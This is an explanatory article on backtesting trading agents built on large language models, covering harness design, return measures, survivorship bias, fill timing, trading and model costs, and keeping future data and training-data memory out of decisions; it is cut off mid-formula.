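# Testing AI trading agents on past markets: how to build a backtest, control what the model remembers, and judge whether its returns show skill

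## What a trading agent's backtest is and what its return contains

A trading agent is a program that asks a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, what to buy and sell, and sends the model's orders to a broker or a simulator. A backtest is a simulation in which the agent trades through a past period, such as the whole of 2022, as if each day were the present. The software that runs the backtest, called the harness, shows the agent data, takes its orders, fills them at historical prices and keeps the records. Backtests are popular because they can replay a year of trading in hours and test later models on exactly the same days.

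A backtest ends with a return, such as 20% over a year. The 20% may come from skill at trading, but it can also come from a rising market or from a model whose training data included how the year turned out. The figure looks the same in every case, though people often take it as proof of skill.

### Where the practice came from

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FinMem*, built one of the early agents of this kind. Their program stores past news and company reports in a layered database, where daily news fades within weeks and annual reports last about a year. It then feeds the highest-ranked items to GPT-4-Turbo. The agent traded five US stocks, one at a time, between October 2022 and April 2023. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading*, built FinAgent, which also uses price charts and ready-made trading signals. Other designs split the work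 among several agents. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes FinCon, in which analyst agents report to a manager agent that makes the trades. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TradingAgents*, modelled their system on a trading firm, including a debate between an optimistic and a pessimistic researcher before the trader decides. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *INVESTORBENCH*, compared thirteen language models in a fixed FinMem-like design, testing them on stocks, cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like a single share and often track an index).

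Many of these systems beat the market in their own tests. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports criticism that some studies chose short test periods in rising markets or tested models on data that had leaked into their training. Brokers have begun to let customers trade through such models. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026, though customers must approve each trade.

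### One decision, from prompt to portfolio value

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes rta-bench-1, a backtest in which the harness writes a prompt after every fifth market close. The prompt starts with fixed instructions, which specify the answer format and that the model manages a long-only portfolio, meaning that it can own stocks but cannot bet against them. Other parts cover the market as a whole, such as the trend of the main index, and list the agent's cash and holdings. The longest part has an entry for each stock the agent may trade, with its recent returns, some standard indicators and up to three headlines from the last 72 hours.

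The model replies with a short list of orders and a reason for each. The portfolio stays the same if the list is empty or the harness cannot parse the reply.

The harness then turns the model's written decisions into simulated trades. Suppose the account holds $100,000 in cash and the model wants 10% of it in a stock that has just closed at $200. The order waits until the next morning, when the stock opens at $202. The harness buys $10,000 worth at that price and charges a cost. In rta-bench-1, the main charge is 5 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percent) plus a tenth of the overnight price jump. The jump here was 1%, or 100 basis points, so the charge is 15 basis points, or $15. If the stock ends the day at $206, the holding is worth $10,198 and the whole account $100,183. The harness records the account's value every trading day for a year and computes every measure below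 from those daily values.

Some harnesses put much less in the prompt and let the model request information. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in its benchmark, KTD-Fin, and prints one decision step by step. The model requested an overview of the market, had the harness rank the stocks by their return over the last 20 days, compared the leaders, ran its draft orders through a risk check, and then submitted its orders. One order put 10% of the portfolio into a stock shown to the model only as "asset_0001". The model's stated reason was that the stock's 20-day return of 33.6% ranked first.

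### The measures

If an agent starts a year with $100,000 and ends it with $110,000, its return is the change in value divided by the starting value, or 10%.

Whether a 10% return is good depends on how the market did over the same period. Researchers measure the market's return with a benchmark index, a published basket of stocks that represents the market, such as the S&P 500 for large US companies. (In machine learning, a "benchmark" is a standard test for comparing models.) If the index returned 12%, the agent trailed it by 2 percentage points. In practice, researchers often compare the agent with a fund that holds the index, such as SPY for the S&P 500.

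Volatility measures how much an agent's returns vary from day to day. It is the standard deviation of the daily returns, multiplied by the square root of 252 (the usual number of trading days in a year) to get a yearly figure. An agent whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.75% has a yearly volatility of about 12%.

Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. If the account fell from $108,000 in April to $97,200 in June before recovering, the drawdown was 10%. A year with a good return can still include a large drawdown. SPY returned 17.2% in 2020 despite a drawdown of 33.7%.

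The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, which is what short-term government debt pays, divided by the volatility of that excess return. If the risk-free rate is constant at 4%, the agent's average return of 10% and volatility of 12% give a ratio of (10 − 4) / 12, or 0.5.

Market beta is the sensitivity of the portfolio to the index. A beta of 0.6 means that on a day when the index gains 1% over the risk-free rate, the portfolio tends to gain 0.6% over it. An agent that keeps 40% of its money in cash and the rest in an index fund has a beta of about 0.6 without any further effort. Alpha is what remains of the return after subtracting what that sensitivity would have earned:

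alpha = (agent's return − risk-free rate) − beta × (index return − risk-free rate)

For the made-up agent this gives (10 − 4) − 0.6 × (12 − 4) = 1.2 percentage points. So an agent can trail the index and still have a positive alpha, because it took less market risk. An agent with a beta of 1.5 would have needed to return more than 16% in the same year to have a positive alpha. Most serious studies also subtract the returns of styles such as growth or momentum ("Separating stock selection from market exposure").

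Researchers define these measures differently, so their figures are hard to compare without checking the formulas. Yu and colleagues compute the cumulative return by adding up daily logarithmic returns, which exaggerates large losses and understates large gains. In one experiment, they report a return of −66.9% from holding Tesla through the second half of 2022, when the actual loss was about 49%. They subtract the risk-free rate when computing the Sharpe ratio, while Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their formula and Zhu and colleagues set it to zero. For the agent above, leaving out the rate raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.83.

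### Five things a return can contain

Wang names four things that a backtest's return mixes with skill. Each can make an agent look better than it is.

Skill is judgement that would also work on stocks and days the agent has not seen. For example, an agent might read in a retailer's quarterly report that unsold goods are piling up while sales slow, and sell the shares before other investors draw the same conclusion.

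An input leak is information from after the decision that reaches the agent through its prompt, data or tools. Suppose a company publishes strong results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York close. If the test harness matches headlines to prices by calendar date, it pairs this headline with the 16:00 price, and the agent buys at that price using news that wasn't yet public.

Model memory is knowledge of later events that the model absorbed in training. A model replaying January 2020 may have read years of writing about the pandemic. It can sell airlines and buy makers of video-call software although nothing in the prompt points that way. (The "memory" in FinMem is something else, a database of past items that the program looks up and passes to the model.)

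Exposure is the part of a portfolio's behaviour that follows the whole market or an investment style. The fund SPY returned 12.1% between 2 January and 11 November 2026. An agent that put all its money into SPY on the first day and made no further trades would have earned almost exactly that return, and would have appeared on a leaderboard as a profitable trader.

A backtest can also show a high return by luck alone. If 32 agents each predict the market's direction by tossing a coin once a month for five months, on average one of them will be right all five times. Researchers can unintentionally select for luck when they choose which result to report. Yu and colleagues ran FinMem with three risk settings and reported the one with the highest return in the test period. In their separate Tesla experiment, the three settings returned +54.7%, −12.5% and −19.4%, which shows how much such a choice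 can matter. One setting may really be better than the others, but a user in 2022 could have earned the published return only by picking the reported setting in advance.

Subtracting the return due to exposure leaves alpha, which still combines skill with leaks, memory and luck, so even a large alpha does not prove skill. Repeating the test with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, averages out some of the luck. It does not remove the effect of a leak, which inflates the return in every run, or the luck that comes from the market history, which is the same in every run.

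### Why a model can know how a past year ended

Older trading programs did not have the memory problem in this form. A rule that buys when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average contains no newspaper articles, but a language model in effect does because of how it is trained. Its developer collects an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word well. Some of that text describes past markets. An article from early 2023, for example, will mention that 2022 was a terrible year for technology shares, and the model can predict the article's words more easily if its weights hold some trace of that fact.

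The training cutoff is the date on which the training data end, according to the developer. Anything from before that date may be in the model's weights, and a harness cannot limit the weights to what was known on an earlier day. The instructions in rta-bench-1 state that the model sees only what was known at that day's close. This is true of the prices and headlines in the prompt, but the instructions don't remove anything the model learned in training.

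Test periods have often overlapped with training data from the start. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on stock news from July 2020 to May 2021. The training cutoffs of the six models in rta-bench-1 run from December 2023, for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, to June 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, so all six may remember 2020 and 2022. The 2026 period starts after the cutoffs of three models and includes the cutoffs of the other three.

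Testing only on days after the model's training cutoff prevents it from remembering the outcomes, but leaves less data to test on. For Claude Haiku 5.5, less than five months of the 2026 period remain. This approach also excludes the 2020 crash and the 2022 bear market, and an investor would surely want to know how an agent behaves in those.

### Two benchmarks: rta-bench-1 and KTD-Fin

Long tests in both benchmarks start before the cutoff, so both use blind runs to hide what the agent is trading. In a named run, the agent sees real company names and dates. In a blind run, the harness replaces the names with aliases such as "S07" or "asset_0042" and the dates with day numbers. The benchmarks' set-ups differ in most other respects.

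| | rta-bench-1 | KTD-Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Described by | Wang, November 2026 | Zhu and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Stocks | 56 large US companies in 11 sectors | The CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies |
| Period | 2020 (crash and rebound), 2022 (falling market), January to November 2026 (rising market) | One stretch of 548 trading days, January 2024 to April 2026 |
| Models | Six small to mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta | Ten leading models, each from a different company |
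| Runs | 91, some named and some blind | Several seeds per model, all blind in the main comparison |
| What the agent sees | Prices, indicators and headlines, all in the prompt | Prices and figures computed from them, through six read-only tools |
| Decisions | After every fifth close | Every trading day |
| Starting money | $100,000 | 1,000,000 yuan |

A read-only tool is a function the agent can call to look up information but not to change data, records or scores. In both benchmarks, the portfolio is long only, orders fill at the next day's opening price, and every trade incurs a cost. Both also split each agent's return into a part from its exposures and a remainder attributed to stock selection.

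For comparison, Wang runs five textbook trading rules, such as following the trend, over the same days and under the same costs. Zhu and colleagues use eighteen conventional machine-learning models trained on earlier Chinese price data. KTD-Fin tests stronger language models over a longer unbroken period, but it includes no news, so it cannot test whether an agent reads headlines well. rta-bench-1 includes news and covers three very different markets, but its models were not their makers' largest.

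## Setting the rules of the test: claim, stocks, period, fills and costs

A backtest can support a narrow claim without supporting a broad one. Suppose an agent traded rta-bench-1's 56 stocks throughout 2022. A narrow claim would be that the agent, starting with $100,000 and making decisions once a week, earned more after costs than an equal-weight portfolio, which puts the same amount into each of those stocks. A broad claim would be that the agent beats the US stock market. Testing the narrow claim requires accurate prices for the 56 companies over that year. The broad claim also has to be tested on companies that have since disappeared and in years when the market behaved differently.

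Each claim names a comparator, the portfolio or rule that the agent has to beat. An index fund shows what the money would have earned without the agent. An equal-weight portfolio of the agent's stocks shows whether choosing among them helped. An agent can beat one and lose to the other, so the researcher has to pick the comparator before the run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* and recommend writing a dated plan before the final test. It should state the stocks, the agent's mandate, the capital, the horizon, the benchmark, the main score and the settings the researcher may still tune. They also recommend keeping a record of failed runs and departures from the plan. Without the plan and the record, a researcher whose agent trailed the index can still report that it had a smaller drawdown or that it beat some other index.

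### Choosing the stocks

The universe is the set of assets the agent may trade. The easiest way to bias it is to use today's list of well-known companies. Suppose an index held 100 companies at the start of a year, five of them went bankrupt and the other 95 returned 10%. An investor who put equal amounts into all 100 earned 4.5%, but a backtest that includes only the survivors shows 10%. This is survivorship bias. Today's list also includes companies that were small at the time and grew large because their shares rose, so the agent chooses among stocks that went on to do well.

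The stock list in rta-bench-1 shows how large the effect can be. It holds 56 of today's large US companies, and an equal-weight portfolio of them returned 40.1% in 2020, while SPY returned 17.2%. An agent picking from this list at random would have looked skilled compared with the index. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% in its blind run of 2020, 8 points more than SPY but 15 points less than the equal-weight portfolio.

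The list beat SPY by 6 points in 2022 and trailed it slightly in 2026. Hindsight would produce this pattern, since companies have had more time to grow into the list since 2020 than since January 2026. Some of the gap may come from the weighting instead, because SPY puts far more money into its largest holdings.

Older studies of investment funds estimated that survivorship bias distorts returns by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. Xu and colleagues warn against applying those estimates to trading agents, and a gap of 23 points in one year suggests they are right.

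A rule for selecting stocks can use information from the future even when it looks neutral. Xu and colleagues point to FinCon, whose developers required each stock to have more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known that total when the test period began. A company whose shares soar attracts coverage, and one that is acquired partway through soon stops appearing in the news, so the rule may favour some outcomes over others. Nobody has estimated how much it changed FinCon's returns. CryptoTrade's developers ran the main tests of their cryptocurrency agent on 2023, but justified their choice of coins with market values from June 2024.

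A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the stocks using only information from before the test period and limiting the claim to those stocks. Picking stocks in 2026 for a test on 2020 does not meet this condition, even if they are picked before the run. If the claim is instead about the whole market, the harness has to rebuild the index's membership on each date, including companies that later left the stock exchange. It also needs a rule for a stock that stops trading while the agent holds it, such as paying out the takeover price or writing the holding down to zero. Xu and colleagues found neither historical membership lists nor exit rules in any of the 14 papers to which the question applied.

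For the narrow claim, using the same list for the agent and the comparator removes much of the bias, because both benefit from the same hindsight. Some bias remains because the list leaves out fast-growing companies that collapsed, which helps an agent that prefers fast-growing companies more than one that prefers slow-growing ones.

### Choosing the period

Published tests are often short. Xu and colleagues could determine the test length for ten papers that used real market prices, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year. The TradingAgents test covered three stocks for three months.

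In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well such results hold up. They built FINSABER, a backtest framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 US stocks, and used it to compare FinMem and FinAgent with conventional trading rules and forecasting models.

Li and colleagues first ran FinMem on the period Yu and colleagues had used, October 2022 to April 2023. For Tesla, the published return was 61.8%, but the new runs returned 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock lost 20.5%. For Microsoft, the published return was 23.3%, but the new runs returned −7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 12.8% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock returned 21.2%. These runs aren't exact replications, since the original used GPT-4-Turbo, but they show how much a six-month result can depend on the set-up.

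Li and colleagues also compare the published figures with results from a test that ran two months longer. FinMem's return on Microsoft falls from 23.3% to −22.0%, which they take as evidence of how sensitive short tests are to their dates. But simply holding Microsoft's shares returned 21.2% over the shorter test and 32.6% over the longer one, so the two extra months can hardly explain the drop. The −22.0% comes from a separate run of FinMem by FinCon's developers, and differences between the two runs probably explain most of the drop.

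Over the full two decades, with the same famous stocks, most of the advantage disappeared. FinMem still earned more than buying and holding on Tesla, at 42.2% a year against 37.8%, but it earned less on Netflix, at 12.6% against 23.9%.

The fairest comparison replaces the famous stocks with stocks chosen by fixed rules. At the start of each year, each rule picked from the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later left the exchange. Each strategy traded every chosen stock separately for a year. The table gives the averages for two of the four rules, one that picked five stocks at random and one that picked the stocks with the strongest recent gains. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts prices from past prices.

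| Strategy | Random stocks: yearly return | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent has the highest return in the table, 14.0%, but a Sharpe ratio of only 0.10. A single portfolio with that return, FinAgent's average volatility of 30.6%, and the 3% risk-free rate that FINSABER uses would have a ratio of about 0.36. A few stocks with enormous gains probably raised the average return while the typical run did poorly. Li and colleagues computed alphas for both agents, and none differed significantly from zero.

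These results count heavily against the published claims for FinMem and FinAgent. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, because the two designs date from 2023 and 2024 and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models. The agents also traded one stock at a time, so the test doesn't show how well they would manage a portfolio. The model may have remembered parts of the two decades, but Li and colleagues argue that this would have helped the agents, which lost anyway.

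A long test can still contain too little of one kind of market. Li and colleagues call a year rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, falling if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. In rising years the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In falling years the figures were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. They conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too bold when they fall. But only 2008 meets their definition of a falling year, so the conclusion about falling prices is based on one financial crisis. The bear market of 2022 just misses the threshold, and 2020 counts as sideways despite its crash.

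Rising, falling and crashing markets test different things. Ignoring interest, a portfolio that always keeps half its money in SPY and half in cash would have gained about 6% in rta-bench-1's 2026 period, when SPY gained 12.1%, and lost about 9% in 2022, when SPY lost 18.6%. The same rule looks too cautious in the first period and prudent in the second. A test run only on a rising market will therefore favour agents that hold a lot of stock, and one run only on a falling market will favour agents that hold cash.

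A crash with a quick rebound tests whether the agent changes its holdings at the right time. In the blind runs of 2020, the agents in Wang's study had on average 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, the market had made up most of its losses, but the agents had raised their share in stocks to only 42%. They had sold near the bottom and bought back late, a mistake an agent has little chance to make in a slow decline like that of 2022.

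The plan should name the periods in advance and require a separate result for each, because a good average can hide disastrous losses during a crash. It should also state each model's training cutoff, because the model may remember what happened before that date. Tests on earlier periods need the protections described in "Keeping the model's memory out of its decisions".

### The price at which an order fills

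An agent that bases its decision on the closing price can't normally buy at that price, because the market has closed by the time it decides. Suppose a stock closes at $100, opens the next morning at $102 and ends that day at $103. A harness that fills the order at the first close records a gain of 3%, while filling it at the next open gives about 1%, which is what an investor could have earned before costs. The error grows when the agent reacts to news, because the same news often moves the price overnight ("Replaying prices and news without showing the future").

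A backtest can fill orders at the closing price without look-ahead if the agent decides before the close. For example, the agent could read prices at 15:30 and place an order for the closing auction, in which the exchange matches orders at a single final price. The harness must then hide all data from after 15:30 when the agent makes its decision. For agents that work with daily data, filling at the next open is simpler and less prone to error.

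Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, examined 30 studies of LLM trading and found at least partial information on the timing of fills in 26. Only seven were clear enough to tell an immediate fill from a delayed one. Yao and Zheng write that their own worked example avoids same-close fills, but its formula multiplies the holdings chosen after one day's close by the return from that close to the next. Read literally, this means buying at a price that has already passed.

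The time a model takes to answer adds a further delay for agents that trade within the day. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* describes an experiment that varied how much the models reasoned and how fast the market moved. More reasoning improved some decisions, but the slower agents also tried to accept expired offers and got stuck with positions they wanted to sell. The harness for an agent that trades within the day should fill each order at the price available after the model's actual response time. The delay hardly matters for an agent that decides after the New York close, because the next open is more than 17 hours away.

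### Trading costs

The broker's commission is the most visible cost, but it is often small. FINSABER charges $0.0049 per share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order. A $10,000 order in a $200 stock incurs the minimum, which is about 1 basis point of the order's value. For a $1,000 order, the minimum is about 10 basis points, so an agent that splits a small account into many orders pays much more relative to the amount it trades.

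The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest price any seller accepts. If those prices are $199.98 and $200.02, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses 4 cents a share, or 2 basis points. The spread is usually wider for small companies and during a market panic, so a fixed charge will be too low in a crash.

Market impact is the price movement that the order itself causes. The harness of rta-bench-1 estimates it as

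impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily trading volume)

Take a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and a trading volume of $1 billion a day. An order of $100,000 is a ten-thousandth of the volume, so the impact is 2% × √0.0001, or 2 basis points, which costs $20. An order of $10 million has an impact of 20 basis points and costs $20,000. The order is 100 times larger but the cost is 1,000 times larger, so a return earned on $100,000 is a poor guide to what the same agent would earn on $1 billion. The harness also caps every order at 1% of the stock's daily volume, or $10 million in this example, because without a cap a simulated agent could buy more shares of a small company than were for sale.

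These costs rise with turnover, the number of times a year the agent replaces its whole portfolio. Suppose that a round trip, buying a position and later selling it, costs 20 basis points. An agent with 14 turnovers a year holds a stock for about 18 trading days on average and pays 14 × 0.2%, or about 2.8% of its portfolio, in annual costs. An agent with 100 turnovers holds a stock for about two and a half days and pays about 20%, so its picks have to beat the comparator by about 20 percentage points a year before costs to match it after costs.

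Turnover figures need a definition, because some researchers count a replaced portfolio once and others count the sale and the purchase separately. Yao and Zheng count both, so their charge of 10 basis points per unit of turnover equals 20 for a round trip. In their example, a fixed formula stands in for the language model and trades ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. It returned 147% with no costs, 131% at 10 basis points per unit of turnover and 108% at 25, compared with 120% for holding the stocks. The assumed cost alone can therefore determine which strategy has the higher return, though the example doesn't measure how well real agents trade.

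The closest thing to such a test on a real agent is a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, which Xu and colleagues cite from *The Alpha Illusion* (2026), by Ye, Han and colleagues. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. If the portfolio's volatility was 20%, a typical figure for a handful of large stocks, that drop corresponds to about 4.2 percentage points of return a year, or the cost of 21 turnovers at 20 basis points each. Xu and colleagues could not reconstruct the ratio or reconcile all the cost components from the published results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a cost of that size is plausible for an agent that trades often. Ye and colleagues list "unmodeled friction", meaning trading costs that the backtest leaves out, among the possible explanations for published profits, in a conclusion quoted by the finance blog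 harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*

Many published profits may have this problem. Yao and Zheng found that only 14 of the 30 studies they reviewed addressed costs or turnover at all, and they rated the treatment as incomplete in all 14.

Xu and colleagues recommend accounting for costs in two steps. The researcher first subtracts costs from a fixed record of trades to measure how much they reduce the return, then reruns the agent with costs included, because having less cash can change what it buys next. Repeating both steps at several cost levels shows where the agent's advantage disappears. If the agent beats its comparator at 5 basis points but trails it at 10, the result depends on a cost assumption that few backtests can verify.

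### The cost of the model

A conventional trading rule costs almost nothing to run, but running an agent means paying for every model call. Li and colleagues report that testing under one of their four selection rules over the two decades, using GPT-4o-mini, cost $31.79 for FinMem and $198.24 for FinAgent, which sends longer prompts and calls the model more often. They estimate about $700 for all four rules. A stronger model can cost many times more per call.

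Unlike trading costs, the bill for model calls doesn't grow with the size of the orders. A bill of $200 a year is 0.2% of a $100,000 account but 20% of a $1,000 one. Model costs therefore reduce returns most in small accounts, while market impact matters most in large ones, so the plan should state the amount of capital and the harness should deduct both costs.

A backtest should also subtract the cost of model calls from the agent's profit above what an index fund would have earned. If an agent turns $100,000 into $113,000 in a year when the fund would have reached $112,000, it has earned $1,000 more than the fund. Paying $1,500 for model calls would then leave the investor $500 worse off than holding the fund, even though the account shows a 13% gain.

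*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TradeLens, a toolkit that makes this comparison by using an agent's trading records and logs to trace profits and costs to particular decisions. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, while GLM-4.7 lost money by timing its trades badly. More capital and more frequent trading only amplified or weakened the value of the agents' timing. The model's bill is smaller relative to a larger account, but the agent still can't earn it back if its decisions add nothing to the return.

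## Replaying prices and news without showing the future

An agent can trade at realistic prices and still see information too early, usually because a record in the harness has the wrong date. Point-in-time data fix this by keeping every past version of a record and noting when each one became available.

### When a record became available

A company's accounts for the first quarter describe the period up to 31 March, but investors may not see them until 28 April. If the harness dates them 31 March, an agent trading on 1 April reads them almost four weeks early. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes a record's reference time, which is the time it describes, from its availability, which is the time people could first know it. Only the availability determines whether the agent may see the record.

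Restated accounts cause a subtler error. Suppose a company reports a quarterly profit of $100 million in April and corrects it to $80 million in November. If the database keeps only the latest figure, an agent trading in May sees $80 million and can sell the shares six months before the correction. A point-in-time database keeps both figures with the date each was published, and returns the latest one available on the day of the decision.

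News articles change too. A publisher may report at 10:00 that a company beat its profit forecast, then correct the headline at 14:00 to say that it missed. If an archive stores the corrected text under the original time, an agent trading at 11:00 sees a fact that readers didn't have yet. If the archive doesn't have the earlier version, the harness should date the corrected text to the time of the correction.

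Text written after the simulated date can also reveal the future. Xu and colleagues warn about the summaries that agents write for their own memory after a trade. If an agent records in June that buying a stock in March was a mistake, and the researcher restarts the test from January without clearing the notes, the agent can use them to avoid the stock. Similarly, a company description written in 2026 may mention products that did not exist in 2020. The developers of MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, update company accounts as the reports come out but give no dates for the company descriptions they use to find similar firms. Each of the 14 papers to which Xu and colleagues applied the timing question documented only part of this timing.

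Time zone errors can shift a record by hours. If the harness reads a New York headline's 16:05 timestamp as UTC, the international reference time, and converts it to New York summer time, the headline appears at 12:05, and the agent reads it well before the close. New York also closes at 13:00 on some days, when a harness that always uses a 16:00 close will let three hours of later news into the decision.

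When a timestamp is uncertain, the backtest should therefore show the news late rather than early. Showing it too late can make the agent miss a real opportunity, but showing it too early can create a profit that no investor could have earned. In rta-bench-1, a headline with a date but no time is treated as published at the end of that day, and one stamped exactly at the close becomes available on the next trading day. A time without a zone is read as New York time, so a headline with an unlabeled UTC time appears a few hours late. This last rule doesn't suit every source, because a headline with an unlabeled California time would appear three hours early.

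*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives every kind of record a timestamp for when it became available. The harness shows the agent a record only if that timestamp is no later than the time of the decision. The agents manage $1 million in S&P 500 stocks, with new data every five minutes. The table compares OpenPM's timestamps with ones that would show the record too early.

| Record | Timestamp that is too early | Timestamp in OpenPM |
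|---|---|---|
| Company filing | Last day of the quarter it describes | Time at which the US securities regulator accepted it |
| Economic statistic | Month it describes | Release date of that version of the figure |
| Five-minute price summary | Start of the five minutes | End of the five minutes |
| News article | Start of its publication day | Publication time plus 30 minutes |

The extra 30 minutes allow time for an article to reach readers, a delay that rta-bench-1 does not account for. OpenPM also updates the list of stocks, so the agent can buy a company's stock only while the company is in the index. The returns needed for scoring are stored in files and columns that the agent cannot read.

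These controls make OpenPM's data unusually clean, but its test covers only 44 trading days in March and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, trading daily, returned 13.7% after the cost of the spread, while SPY returned 5.8%. Cai and colleagues do not present this single run as proof of alpha. In another test, five models built portfolios from identical stock scores produced by a separate set of analyst agents. Four of the five beat an equal-weight portfolio of the top-ranked stocks on average when GPT-5 had produced the scores, but none did when DeepSeek-V3.2 had. Correct timestamps rule out the possibility that such results came from showing the models later data, but 44 days are too few to rule out luck.

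### A headline published at 16:05

Suppose a stock closes at $100 at 16:00 and the company publishes strong results at 16:05. The stock opens the next day at $104 and closes at $104.10. If the harness matches news to prices by calendar date and fills orders at the close, the agent buys at $100 and the harness records a gain of 4.1% by the next close. An investor who read the headline and bought at the next open would have gained about 0.1% before costs.

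Wang measured this error by testing a simple rule on the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a lowered outlook, it sells the stock short, betting that the price will fall. The rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade over 444 trades when headlines were joined by calendar date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 basis points a trade over 458 trades when headlines were replayed by publication time and trades started at the next open.

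The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points in the calendar-date test but lost an average of 8.3 when Wang replayed the headlines by publication time. If each of these headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the calendar-date test lost an average of about 15.5 basis points, and the rule's entire profit came from trading at prices that were no longer available.

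The error affects some kinds of news much more than others. Companies often publish results in the evening, so 39% of the earnings headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of the headlines about analysts' ratings. Wang sorted the headlines from all three periods into 22 combinations of event type and good or bad news, and measured how far the stock moved in the expected direction the next day, relative to SPY. Five of the 22 moves were statistically significant when headlines were matched to returns by calendar date, but none was when they were matched by publication time and returns were measured from the next open. Bad earnings news seemed to predict a move of 0.79%, but only 0.08% remained for an investor who could trade at the next open.

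Language-model agents gained much less from the error. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening's headlines before they made their decisions, but still filled their orders at the next open. Over 18 pairs of runs, their returns averaged 1.4 percentage points lower than with correctly timed news, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9. Filling orders at the next open gives some protection against this error. In stocks with an after-close headline, the agents' decisions earned 0.53% more than SPY over five days when measured from the earlier close, a difference that was not significant. Measured from the next open, they earned no more than SPY.

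However, the early headlines increased the agents' maximum drawdown by 2.0 points, so joining news to prices by calendar date can distort a test without raising the return. The section "Separating stock selection from market exposure" covers whether the agents benefited from correctly timed headlines.

### How much each timing error matters

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures five errors separately. Its reference test uses data up to one day's close, buys at the next open and measures returns from open to open. The paper then changes one convention at a time and keeps the stocks, model, portfolio rule and costs the same. The tests cover large US and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024. Each model ranks the stocks, and the portfolio holds the top tenth in equal amounts.

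One error is to give the model centred averages. A five-day average centred on Wednesday runs from Monday to Friday, so a model that uses it on Wednesday has two days of future prices. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the averages reached three days ahead. Another error is to let a model use a full day's prices and trading volume and then buy at that day's opening price.

The table gives the Sharpe ratios for US stocks with five-day forecasts, after costs of 5 basis points. The linear model and the neural network learn from past data, while the momentum rule picks the stocks with the highest 20-day returns.

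| | Linear model | Neural network (LSTM) | Momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio in the reference test | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Change with centred averages | +19.43 | +4.67 | 0.00 |
| Change when buying at the same day's open | +21.65 | +4.26 | +5.41 |
| Change when scaling inputs with averages from all years | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Change when using later prices to find related stocks | −0.05 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
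| Change when buying at the same day's close | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.03 |

Centred averages and same-day-open fills produce very high Sharpe ratios, while the other three errors make little difference. The momentum rule doesn't use the averages, so centring them has no effect on it. A Sharpe ratio above 20 should make any researcher suspect a leak, but the neural network's ratio of about 5 could be mistaken for the result of an excellent strategy.

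The small effect of buying at the same close differs from Wang's result for the headline rule, probably because the models of Zhang and colleagues use only prices and volume up to the close, which are weak predictors of how a large company's shares will move overnight. Wang's calendar-date test combined the early fill with news from after the close, which often moves the price overnight. Zhang and colleagues changed only one convention at a time, so their results don't show the combined effect of two errors. They also did not test language-model agents, which may ignore a leaked figure that a statistical model would use.

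### Testing the replay for leaks

Zhang and colleagues checked their reference test by altering the data from after the decision. The linear model's scores stayed the same in the reference test but changed when the model used centred averages. Fonseca formalises this idea as a requirement called temporal non-interference. The term comes from computer security, where a program satisfies non-interference if its public output does not depend on secret inputs. In a backtest, the secret inputs are the records from after the decision.

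Let D and D′ be two versions of the data. The requirement is that, for every decision time t:

if D and D′ agree on every record available by t, then decision(t, D) = decision(t, D′)

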